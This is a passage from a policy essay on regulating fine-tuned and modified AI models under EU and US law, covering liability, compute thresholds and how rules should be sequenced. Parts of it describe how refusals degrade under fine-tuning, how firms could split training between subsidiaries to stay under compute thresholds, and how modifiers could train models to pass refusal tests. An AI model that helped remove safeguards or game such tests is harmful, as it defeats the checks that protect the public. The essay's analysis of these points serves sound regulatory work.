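Laufer and colleagues assume perfect enforcement. When enforcement is imperfect, a fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose the developer has met its floor of 0.5 and the modifier would gain 0.0625 by ignoring a floor of 1.0. If the regulator catches one offender in a hundred, the fine must be at least 6.25, which is more than six times what the product would earn if both companies complied. Few small firms could pay it. The developer would gain more by breaking its own rule, about 0.16, but developers are few and easy to inspect. If the chance of detection were 50%, a fine of 0.33 would be enough.

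Weak enforcement can also make the backfiring worse. If the developer expects modifiers to meet a safety floor of 0.49, it may contribute nothing. If the modifier then expects no inspection and adds only its usual 0.25, final safety is 0.25, half the level without any rule. This happens only if the developer is wrong about enforcement, which is quite possible when a law is new.

The model also assumes that modification never reduces safety, although fine-tuning on harmless data often does. Suppose fine-tuning destroys half of the developer's safety work. Each unit of that work is then worth half as much to the developer, so the developer contributes 0.125 instead of 0.25, and only 0.0625 of this survives. The modifier still adds 0.25, so the total is about 0.31 instead of 0.5. Fragile safeguards therefore lower safety both because some of the developer's work is lost and because developers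 have less reason to do it.

A safety floor for the developer is also less useful in this case. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 at release and half of it disappears, final safety is 0.5 and the developer only breaks even. A floor on the safety that remains after ordinary fine-tuning would be better, since it would reward developers for methods such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

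A single safety score can also hide a trade-off between dangers. The medical company might make its chatbot's advice to patients much safer while weakening its refusals to help with weapons. Whether its total score rose or fell would depend on how the regulator weighed the two changes. A company could reach a minimum total score by improving whatever is cheapest to improve, so a real rule would need separate minimums for the most serious dangers.

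The profit formulas also assume that customers pay for safety. This is plausible for a medical chatbot, since clinics don't want to hurt their patients, but customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers from a biological attack. If safety brings in no revenue, neither company does any safety work without a rule. A weak rule then can't make things worse, but floors for both companies add costs and no longer raise profits, so companies will probably oppose them.

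The deepfake maker doesn't fit the model, because a safer product is worth less to people who want a harmful one. The theorem about backfiring also excludes developers that receive no share of the modifier's revenue, as is usual for those who publish open weights. The model is most informative about legitimate businesses that build on hosted AI models and least informative about the cases that worry governments most.

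### The gap between the two sets of duties

The EU has rules for both original developers and modifiers, but these rules sometimes leave a gap. A modifier who stays below the one-third compute threshold normally has none of the duties of a model provider. The original developer may have complied fully with its own duties and can point out that somebody else changed the model.

Orrick notes that neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible for such a change. It thinks responsibility implicitly stays with the original developer, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name. This would be awkward, because the developer would have to document a model it may never have seen, and the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer what they did.

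Orrick advises developers to close the gap by contract. They could require customers to report modifications, allow audits, supply documentation and pay any fine that results from a breach. These terms suit a hosted model with paying customers, but an open-weight developer that used them could lose its exemption from some of the Act's duties, which requires a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The guidelines allow reasonable restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, but a requirement to report every change and submit to audits probably goes further.

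In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg show how serious the gap could be with the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from the internet forum 4chan. If only original developers count as providers, the organisation has no duty to test the resulting bot, and neither does the developer, because it didn't do the fine-tuning. The rules for users of high-risk systems don't apply, because a chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. Hacker and Holweg reject this reading of the Act and argue that some modifiers must count as providers. The Commission accepted the principle, but its compute threshold would still not cover the hate speech bot.

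Companies also have good reason to avoid becoming providers. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to arrange their roles and contracts to prevent this, and advise them to do so. For example, they think a company that puts its own name on a modified model, as in "PromptCompany-GPT", should count as its provider, but could escape responsibility by calling the same model "UnicornGPT" instead.

Under the proposed solution, the original developer would test the base model under general conditions and publish the results, and the modifier would test the changed model in the setting where people will use it. The proposal would also replace a threshold based only on compute with one that also considers new or increased risks, and give small firms simpler ways to comply.

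*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) supports a similar division for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises when someone connects the model to particular tools. But it can more reliably prevent the model from reproducing sensitive training data than hundreds of agent builders each adding their own filter. This suggests giving each duty to whoever can perform it best, with a rule for who must act when no one's assigned duties cover a risk.

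### Splitting the work between companies

The gap also invites companies to divide a project on purpose. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presumed systemic risk. Its subsidiary then trains the model further, using 30% as much compute:

0.3 × (8 × 10^24) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the finished model took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the threshold. But the parent company stayed below the threshold, and the subsidiary used less than a third of the original compute. If the law treats them as unrelated companies, neither has the duties for systemic risk, unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds.

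Under the guidelines, as Orrick explains, further training by the original provider "or on their behalf" remains part of the same model's lifecycle. A subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions would probably count as acting on the parent's behalf, so the Commission could add the two amounts together. The outcome is less clear if the subsidiary has its own managers and customers, or if the parent sells it before the further training begins.

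The wording doesn't cover groups of modifiers, so subsidiaries of a company that didn't train the original model could divide a large modification between them. The guidelines also don't specify whether to add the amounts together when a single company makes several changes over time, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked at similar techniques, mainly under an American executive order that the Trump administration has since revoked. They recommended counting fine-tuning towards a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that performance measurably improves at about that level. A lower limit would catch a subsidiary that adds 30%, but a company could respond by creating more subsidiaries. They also estimated that using an existing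 model to help train a new one can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A company might therefore match a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP with 5 × 10^24, and stay well below the threshold.

Williams and colleagues propose looking at who has economic control over the work, which would deal with subsidiaries better than another percentage threshold. California's SB 53 already counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, and a law could count compute the same way. This approach wouldn't help with independent modifiers who build on one another's work, since no single company controls their combined compute.

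### How other industries pass on an approval

Regulators of physical products have dealt for decades with companies that change other companies' products. Reed and colleagues cite a comparison between AI supply chains and manufacturing, where one company's part routinely goes into another's product. Regulators commonly let the second company rely on the first company's approval within stated limits. If the second company goes beyond those limits, it has to prove safety again, at least for whatever it changed.

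| Product | What the first approval covers | Change within the limits | Change beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A design and the conditions for operating it safely | Lighter requirements for minor changes | The modifier tests the change and its effect on the whole aircraft, then applies for a supplemental certificate |
| US vehicles built in stages | A chassis with written conditions for completing it | The final manufacturer can rely on the chassis maker's statements | The final manufacturer needs its own evidence that the vehicle complies |
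| Medicines | A formula and a way of making it | The maker notifies the regulator | The regulator must approve the change before sale |

Vehicles built in stages are a closer parallel to AI than aircraft are, because the first manufacturer knows that its product is unfinished. One company may build an ambulance's chassis and cab, and another may add the body and medical equipment. Under US federal rules, the chassis maker must supply a document that addresses each relevant safety standard in one of three ways. The maker can state that the finished vehicle will comply if nobody alters certain parts. It can list conditions for completing the vehicle, such as a maximum weight. Or it can state that it makes no promise about the standard because the chassis doesn't largely determine compliance. The final manufacturer then certifies the finished ambulance.

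Williams and colleagues explain that medicine regulators distinguish between small and large changes and have a process for copies. The maker of a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original, which in the US includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. The closest parallel in AI is a quantized (compressed) model. Its maker could show that it refuses dangerous requests as often as the original does, without having to repeat every test.

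EU product law already allows some inherited approval, because a change that the first assessment foresaw doesn't count as a substantial modification. According to CERRE, EU product guidance adds that nobody needs to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect. CERRE's series on the AI Act received support or input from Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others, which have an interest in light rules for updates, but these points come from the law and official guidance.

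### What a developer could promise about a model

An AI developer could make the same three kinds of statement as a chassis maker. If it filtered material about certain weapons out of the training data, it might promise that the model lacks detailed knowledge of them unless a modifier adds it. It might promise that the model's refusals are adequate only if the modified version passes a specified test. It would make no promise about medical advice, which depends almost entirely on the modifier's data.

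Suppose the test contains 500 dangerous requests and the original model refuses 490 of them, or 98%. The developer's safety assessment allows for a drop to 95%, or 475 refusals. The medical company fine-tunes the model and finds that it now refuses only 410. This is below the limit, so the company must either repair and retest the model or produce its own evidence that the model is safe enough. If the model had refused 485, the company could have kept the record and relied on the developer's assessment for that risk.

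Limits of this kind should depend more on test results than on the amount of training data, for the same reason that compute is a poor trigger. The test should also allow for chance. A model that refuses 95% of such requests on average would often score from 93% to 97% on a set of 500, so the company should repeat a borderline test with new questions. Developers would have to keep some questions secret, or modifiers could train their models to pass.

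Developers would be tempted to set the limits too narrowly. CERRE observes that the provider of a high-risk system can choose how much its first assessment covers, which determines who has to do the later work. A developer could promise nothing about a model once anyone has fine-tuned it, leaving thousands of customers to repeat the same expensive tests. A regulator could forbid this for any modification that the developer sells or advertises. A company that charges customers for fine-tuning should be able to tell them when its safety results still hold.

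This arrangement would set minimum requirements for both the developer and the modifier, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The developer would have to build safeguards that keep working under the uses it promotes, and the modifier would have to check that they did.

### Why freely copied software is harder

A modified model can inherit approval only if the original model was approved. CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems usually lack the initial assessment that a high-risk system has, so there is no agreed baseline for comparison. A government would first have to require such an assessment for the original models, at least the most capable ones. Otherwise the medical company could show that its chatbot is as safe as the original without anyone knowing whether the original was safe.

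It is also harder to tell which parts of a model a change has affected, which weakens the modifier's defence in product liability too. The rule about not repeating unaffected tests would therefore save less work for AI than for machines. Modifiers would need to rerun a broad set of cheap tests after every change and run expensive ones only if the cheap ones reveal a problem.

Some modified models are made by merging several originals. Each original might come with different limits, and a merged model that stays within all of them could still behave in a way that none of the developers tested. The safest rule would be to require a merged model to pass the tests itself rather than inherit approval from its originals. That would burden hobbyists, so a regulator might apply the rule only to merged models that people sell or use in products.

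The developer of a hosted model can change it after a modifier has finished working on it. CERRE describes a recruitment system whose accuracy changes significantly when its supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer version. A truck chassis, by contrast, stays the same after a company builds an ambulance on it. The original developer would therefore also need duties to modifiers, such as giving them notice before an update and keeping the old version available long enough for them to test the new one.

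Problems can also spread between products that nobody has modified improperly. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery, and two others use its scores to guide anaesthesia and to watch for complications. The supplier of the first system improves it for elderly patients, within the limits of its approval. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may perform worse even though they haven't changed. Approving each product separately can't prevent this, so someone at the hospital has to test them together.

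The biggest difference between aircraft and AI models is that nobody needs permission to run a copy of a model. An aircraft needs an airport, and it has a registration number, an owner and a certificate that officials can inspect. A copied model runs just as well without any of these, so the deepfake maker would lose nothing by ignoring the developer's limits.

Inherited approval can still work where someone other than the modifier asks for proof, such as a clinic that buys a chatbot, a medical regulator or a company that hosts the model. Nobody asks for proof when an open-weight model never becomes a commercial product, so the minimum requirements for its original developer have to cover what strangers might do with the weights.

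## Rules combined with liability and guidance

Regulators can inspect only a small share of modified models, so many breaches of a safety rule will stay hidden until someone gets hurt. The injured person may then sue, and the rule, the company's records and any official guidance can all become evidence. Rules, liability and guidance therefore affect one another even when legislators design them separately.

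### Why use both rules and liability

Economists long treated safety rules and liability as substitutes, and advised governments to pick whichever cost less to run. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave an early formal argument for using both. In this model, a firm can make accidents less likely by spending money on care. The firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how the possible harm varies among firms.

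The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody. This is too strict for firms that could do little harm and too lax for those that could do a lot. Liability adjusts to each firm, because a firm that could cause more harm also expects to pay more. But victims may not sue, and the damages may exceed the firm's assets. The firm then acts as if the harm were only

**q × min(h, y)**

where h is the harm, y is the firm's assets and q is the chance of a lawsuit.

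In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The figures correspond to an accident probability of e^(−x/10) for a firm that spends x dollars on care. The ideal amount is then 10 × ln(h/10), or about $69 for the least dangerous firm and $92 for the most dangerous. If the regulator relies on a rule alone, the best standard is $86.12, which is right for a firm that could cause the average harm of $55,000. If firms are also liable, the best standard may be lower:

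| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Who spends more than the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Firms that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Firms that could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Nobody |

In the first row, liability makes nearly every firm spend more than $70, so the regulator can stop overburdening the least dangerous ones. In the last row, fear of a lawsuit would make even the most dangerous firm spend only about $80, which is less than the rule already requires, so liability has no effect. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, a rule adds nothing to liability.

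The savings in this example are small. In the first two rows, the combination saves less than 20 cents per firm compared with the better single instrument, out of a total cost of about $95. The model also leaves out the cost of running courts and agencies. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), lists this cost as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation, along with who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay and whether they will face a lawsuit. Liability has a cost advantage because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check firms that may never cause one.

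An extension of the model, in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't, fits the medical company better. Firms expect a hidden factor to add $10,000 to the harm. If it actually adds $20,000, the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81, and if it adds nothing, the regulator needs no standard. The medical company didn't know that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The prospect of a lawsuit can't make a firm guard against a danger it has never considered, but a rule that requires a short test can.

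### When courts are unpredictable

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; revised 1990) gives another reason to combine rules and liability. In its model, victims always sue and firms can always pay, but firms don't know how much care a court will require. Under negligence law, they pay only if they fall short of that level.

Suppose a modifier can choose between no safety test, a short test and a long test. The percentages in this invented example are the chances that a court would find the company careless after an accident:

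| Test | Cost of test | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost, erratic courts | Company's expected cost, predictable courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €5,500 (55%) | €10,000 (100%) |
| Short | €4,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 | €6,000 (50%) | €6,000 (50%) |
| Long | €5,000 | €3,500 | €8,500 | €6,680 (48%) | €5,175 (5%) |

The short test is best for society. If courts are erratic, the company skips testing, because a test hardly improves its chances in court. If courts are more predictable, it buys the long test, because this nearly removes the risk of losing.

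A rule that requires the short test solves the first problem but not the second. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, a rule makes the second problem worse. Firms infer that no court will accept less than the legal minimum, so a firm close to the minimum expects a higher risk of losing in court and takes even more care. For the same reason, when firms are also liable, the best minimum is usually below the ideal level of care.

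Modified models probably resemble the first case, since courts have not settled how much retesting a modifier must do. Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering as their example of a technology too new for firms to know what courts will expect. An additional rule may become less useful as courts decide more cases.

### Rich and poor modifiers

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected to both arguments. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, a regulator could simply require the ideal level of care, so the model can't explain why liability is still needed. Shavell's result depends on courts setting damages too low. If only half of victims sue, courts could award double damages to those who do. Schmitz shows that if courts correct damages in this way and all firms have the same wealth, one instrument is always enough. Liability works best if firms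 are rich enough, and otherwise a rule does.

Combining a rule with liability becomes useful again when firms differ in wealth. The rule constrains firms that can't afford to pay damages, while liability gives richer firms a reason to do more than the rule requires. Modifiers range from one-person businesses to pharmaceutical companies, so these differences in wealth are probably the best economic argument for applying both to them.

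It also suggests that poor firms need the rule most, but real laws often go easier on small companies. The EU simplifies their paperwork, and California reserves its strictest duties for developers with high revenue. These laws can still make sense, because the largest developers can probably cause more harm, whereas Schmitz assumes that a firm's wealth doesn't affect how much harm it might cause. But a poor modifier working on a very capable model may need a rule as much as a rich one does.

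Money can't fully compensate someone for death or a serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) shows that combining liability with regulation may be best for such harms when potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the risk.

All these results assume that someone can enforce the rule. The deepfake maker expects neither an inspection nor a lawsuit, so adding a second unenforceable instrument to the first achieves nothing.

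### Breach of a rule as proof of a defect

The law can connect rules and liability directly. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If the harm is also typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. The company can try to rebut both presumptions.

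Liability strengthens rules that regulators can't fully enforce. A company that expects no inspection still has to consider that a victim's lawyer may discover a breach. Rules also leave the lawyer less to prove, because showing that a chatbot failed a required safety test is much easier than explaining why it gave a particular dangerous answer.

The wording of the rule matters because the directive's test is whether the *product* complied. If a law requires only that a modifier run a test, a company that skipped it could argue that it broke a duty about its own conduct but that the chatbot itself met every requirement. A law requiring the modified model to refuse at least 95% of a set of dangerous requests would leave less room for this argument.

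A technical breach risks deciding a case it has little to do with. The directive limits this by requiring a connection between the rule and the harm, so a missing copyright policy wouldn't help a patient sue over liver damage. Companies will also fight harder against new safety rules if each one makes them easier to sue. And the presumption has no effect where there is no rule to break, as is the case for nearly every modifier under the EU's one-third compute threshold.

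American oil spill law links rules and liability differently. Van Erp, Faure and colleagues explain in *The Concept of Smart Mixes for Transboundary Environmental Harm* that the Oil Pollution Act normally caps what a tanker owner has to pay, but the owner can lose the cap if a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. A similar cap for modifiers would make insurance easier to price and give them a strong reason to comply with safety rules. EU countries couldn't use it for claims under the Product Liability Directive, which forbids such caps.

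### Compliance as a defence

A law could also protect companies that follow the rules. The EU directive offers very little such protection. A company escapes liability only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, for example because the law demanded a feature that turned out to be dangerous. American negligence law was similar when Kolstad and colleagues were writing. They reported that no court accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence.

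A broader defence would give companies certainty and a reason to comply even where inspections are rare, but it could also leave them with no reason to exceed the legal minimum. In the first row of Shavell's example, a standard of $70 is enough only because liability makes most firms spend more, up to about $89. If meeting the standard were a complete defence, every firm would stop at $70. The regulator would then have to raise the standard back to $86.12, and the combination would lose its advantage. A legal minimum for AI would also quickly become outdated, because a set of test questions can't cover methods of getting around refusals that haven't been developed yet.

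Thresholds also mean that a company can comply with rules that impose no duties on it. The medical company complies with the EU's rules for general-purpose models in this way, even if its chatbot is unsafe. A compliance defence should therefore cover only risks that the regulator has addressed. A modest version would treat a passed safety test as evidence of reasonable care, but the patient could still argue that the company had seen warning signs the test missed.

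### Guidance as a measure of reasonable care

In negligence cases, courts often consider official guidance and usual industry practice, though neither is decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. It reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

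If a government recommended a short safety test after any fine-tuning, the medical company would learn what to do and a court could compare the company's conduct with the recommendation. Court decisions would also become more predictable. In the invented example above, that is enough to move the company from no test to the long one, so guidance could achieve some of the effect of a rule before a legislature passes one.

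Companies may avoid clear guidance because claimants can quote it against them. An original developer that publishes 500 recommended test questions creates a standard that its customers, and perhaps the developer itself, may later fail to meet, so its lawyers may prefer vague advice such as "test appropriately". A modifier may similarly refuse to sign a code that it could break by accident. It is unclear how often this happens. Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but that Code is mainly about dealing with regulators rather than claimants.

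Legislators could reduce this problem by letting a company cite recognised guidance it followed, while providing that departing from guidance isn't carelessness in itself. This protects companies partly at the expense of victims, so it would be hard to justify for guidance that the industry wrote alone. Guidance matters less under the Product Liability Directive, because the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness and only a breach of mandatory requirements triggers the presumption of defect.

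### Records that become evidence

Safety rules often require companies to keep records and report incidents, which also helps claimants. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, but only evidence the company has. If the company never tested the chatbot after fine-tuning, it has no bad results to disclose. A rule that requires the company to test the chatbot and record the results fills this gap.

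The drawback is that people may become less candid. Suppose an engineer at the medical company writes that refusals fell from 98% to 82% after fine-tuning. A regulator would want to know this, but a claimant's lawyer would also show it to the court. The company may start to discuss such problems only by phone, or report only the incidents it can't hide. Regulators would then hear less about near misses, even though knowing about them could help other modifiers before anyone gets hurt.

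US aviation law offers a partial solution. It bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but lets them obtain the underlying facts. A law on AI incidents could likewise keep a company's report to the regulator out of court while leaving its test results and chat logs available. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies would attach embarrassing documents to incident reports to keep them out of court. The directive's safeguards for confidential information would not provide this protection, because they restrict who sees a document but still let the claimant use it.

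### Liability for other people's changes

Liability can also make original developers forbid useful modifications. Suppose a developer earns €200 from each fine-tuning customer, and one customer in 10,000 causes €5 million of harm that the developer has to pay for. The expected cost is €500 per customer, so the developer loses €300 per customer on average. It might stop offering fine-tuning, even if the average customer would gain €5,000 from it.

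A developer that hosts its model could raise the price by €300 instead, and most customers would still benefit. This doesn't work for an open-weight model that people download for free. It is also difficult when nobody knows how likely the harm is, because neither the developer nor an insurer can calculate a price.

The economic models can't show how serious this problem is. Schmitz explicitly assumes that every activity is worth continuing, so no firm in the model ever withdraws a product. A result that favours combining rules with liability therefore doesn't account for the modifications that firms would withdraw.

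The directive may add to the problem because a developer that consents to a modification can remain responsible for defects the modification causes. The developer could protect itself by forbidding changes in its licence and then ignoring people who make them anyway. This would take away careful companies' permission to modify the model without stopping careless ones.

The EU exempted non-commercial open-source software to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. For commercial developers, a legislature could base liability on specific failures, such as not testing how ordinary fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards, and provide that permission to modify a model never creates liability by itself. But under this rule, a victim might receive no compensation if a careful developer's customer went bankrupt.

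### When federal law overrides the states

In the United States, the states make most product liability law and have passed the main laws on AI safety. Congress can override both. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims about its safety, because the statute on medical devices has a clause that expressly overrides different state requirements. The statute on prescription drugs had no such clause, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a state-law claim about a drug's warning label that federal regulators had approved.

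A single national law would spare small modifiers from following dozens of state laws. But it could leave a gap if it removed state rules and lawsuits while regulating only the largest developers.

The 2026 proposals carry this risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would override state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the override covers state laws related to AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

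If "AI development" includes fine-tuning, a state couldn't require the medical company to retest its model during those three years, and the federal audits wouldn't cover the company. The exceptions in the final text would determine whether injured people could still sue under state law.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a different draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The duty of care could make up for lost state-law claims, but only if enforcement isn't left to the government alone and victims such as the patient with liver damage can sue for a breach.

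Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October that a House Democrat had drafted a bill to expand liability by making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had judged in late September that Congress was unlikely to act on such dangers before the November elections. Neither proposal is known to have become law by early December, so state law still applies.

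In the EU, by contrast, member states may not adopt product liability rules stricter or weaker than the directive's, but their negligence laws still apply, and people can still bring claims under data protection law.

### The medical company under EU law

Suppose the medical company first sells its chatbot in a country that has put the new directive into national law, and does so in mid-December 2026, late enough for that directive to apply. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't clearly cover software.

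Under the AI Act, the company is far below the compute threshold for becoming the provider of a general-purpose model, but it must make sure patients know they are talking to an AI system. Williams and colleagues point out that EU data protection law covers personal data used for fine-tuning, so the company needs a lawful basis for training on conversations between doctors and patients. None of these rules requires the company to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

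If the chatbot diagnoses patients, it may be a medical device. If it is, the company needs evidence that the device is safe and enough financial cover for possible claims. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices would also apply, but not until August 2028.

For an ordinary open-weight model under a free licence, the original developer needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, but even the Code of Practice doesn't expressly include a test of how harmless fine-tuning affects refusals. Nobody has to send the company advice on retesting, though it could find voluntary advice itself.

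The patient with liver damage has three possible defendants:

| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical company | Strict liability as the manufacturer, or negligence for not retesting | It may not have enough money |
| Original developer | Strict liability for a defective component | The model refused such questions at release, and the directive doesn't cover non-commercial open-source projects |
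| Clinic | Contract or negligence under national law | The patient must show that the clinic should have checked the chatbot |

If the chatbot is a medical device and did not meet a safety requirement, the patient can use the presumption of defect. If it only gives general health information, there may be no relevant requirement that the company had to meet. The patient would then have to rely on the directive's other presumptions, such as the one for technically complex cases, and his claim would be harder to prove.

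Some risks remain uncovered. No one has to test whether the chatbot still refuses to help with weapons, and the victims of an attack would struggle to prove that a medical chatbot was defective because it gave such help. A clinic that loses only money can't use the directive. The directive may also not apply to harm that a model causes during testing, before it reaches the market. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about such cases. Stanciuc quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, who wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

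### The deepfake maker under EU law

The AI Act's ban on nudification systems has applied since 2 December, but it probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who uploads a model without a commercial purpose. National criminal law may cover that person. Under a 2024 directive on violence against women, EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. That offence concerns images, so someone who shares only the model may not be liable unless national law goes further or treats the upload as helping others commit the crime.

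Data protection law is more promising. Photographs of an identifiable woman are personal data, and the exemption for purely personal activities generally doesn't cover publishing to the whole internet. The model's weights may also be personal data, but this is less certain. She could complain to the authorities or claim compensation for distress, even without a medically recognised injury, but she would first need to identify the maker.

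The original developer is harder to hold responsible, although it is easier to find. Its image generator is probably not a model with systemic risk. The developer would argue that the nudification ban didn't require its safeguards to prevent the retraining, because this was a significant technical modification. The woman could claim that the generator was a defective product if she suffered a recognised psychological injury. She would then have to show that people are entitled to expect protection against retraining, though no known safeguard can stop someone from training the model on photographs of a new person.

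The site that hosts the model is her most practical target. She can report the model under the Digital Services Act without knowing the maker's name. If the site then knows the model is illegal but leaves it online, the site can lose its protection from liability. Voluntary guidance might persuade other sites to refuse the same model, but it won't influence the maker.

Even if the site removes the model, people who have already downloaded it can keep making images in private, where no one is likely to discover them. The victim may also receive no compensation if nobody identifies the maker. A compensation fund under the Product Liability Directive might not help, because it would cover only damage caused by defective products. A generator that did what its user trained it to do may not count as defective.

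## In what order to introduce the instruments

Some gaps in the law on modified models are a matter of timing. If the medical company's chatbot is a high-risk system, its duties under the EU's AI Act start only in August 2028, and in early December 2026 the ban on nudification systems was just a few days old. Each instrument needs staff, expertise and political support, so a government can't introduce them all at once. It has to decide where to start and what would make it go further.

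### The case for starting mildly

A common answer is to try the mildest instrument first. Gunningham and Sinclair picture enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, and moves on to fines, criminal penalties and the loss of a licence only for firms that still don't comply. A government can hold whole instruments in reserve in the same way, using one only if another misses a benchmark announced in advance. It can also pass a law but hold back the penalties. For example, it could require modifiers to retest their models and start fining them only if a survey found that many ignored the duty.

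Introducing the stricter instrument later saves money if most firms never need it. It also avoids some conflicts, because a voluntary scheme can start without interference from a detailed rule. And the regulator has time to learn about the problem before writing rules.

Gunningham and Sinclair give the example of the American nuclear industry, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after a near-meltdown. The institute relied on education, peer pressure and shaming, and became one of the most effective schemes of its kind. But some plants didn't respond, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the federal regulator, which had the power to close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair credit the scheme's success to the background threat of closure.

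AI modifiers have no such institute, and escalation is harder when the middle of the pyramid is missing. EU law has this gap for small modifiers. There is voluntary advice at the bottom and a ban on nudification systems near the top, but in between, a company that neglects to retest its model faces only the prospect of a lawsuit.

Evidence from environmental regulation weakly supports starting with help and advice. Clist, Gouldson and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of policy instruments for modern regulation*, studied British efforts to reduce landfill, waste crime and water pollution from farms. They recommend making firms aware of a problem and able to deal with it before applying incentives or legal standards, and leaving court action until last because it costs the most. However, they found too little data for a full quantitative comparison, so this order rests mainly on theory and on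 the views of people involved in the programmes.

### When a mild start is a mistake

Gunningham and Sinclair advise against gradual escalation when there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, or when the regulator and the firm have no continuing relationship. A firm may cooperate with a mild regulator because it expects the regulator to come back, but an inspector may visit a small employer so rarely that the inspector has only one chance to influence it. A stricter first step can then make sense, particularly if the risk is high.

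Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but most open-weight models couldn't cause a catastrophe however people modified them, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify strict rules for all of them. Strict rules from the start are justified for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon once someone removed its refusals. If a government tried guidance first and it failed, stricter rules would arrive after the weights were public. The developer might behave better next time, but people would still have the first model. Duties on developers of such models therefore have to apply before release, even if no modified model has yet hurt anyone.

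A model can become more dangerous years after its release, because its weights stay available while modifiers' methods improve. An opponent could argue that the danger isn't imminent, because OpenAI's own attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous fell short of the company's "High" risk level. But if a government waits until the danger is imminent, it may be too late to restrict anything.

The deepfake maker is the clearest example of someone with whom regulators have no relationship. Officials can't send a warning letter or a fine to someone they can't identify, so a stricter rule may do no better than persuasion. Governments will probably achieve more by escalating against parties they deal with repeatedly, such as hosts, model-sharing sites and original developers.

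The same exception may apply to the medical company. The regulator could locate it, but there are so many modifiers that the regulator might never contact it. This is a reason to make one easy duty, such as a short safety test after fine-tuning, binding fairly early.

### Guidance first and direct rules last

Williams and colleagues recommend an order that partly follows the logic of escalation:

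1. Governments publish voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers now.
2. When they first regulate original developers, they include duties concerning later modifications.
3. They monitor harm involving AI models and investigate whether modified versions caused it.
4. If enough harm occurs despite the guidance and the upstream duties, they consider targeted rules for modifiers.

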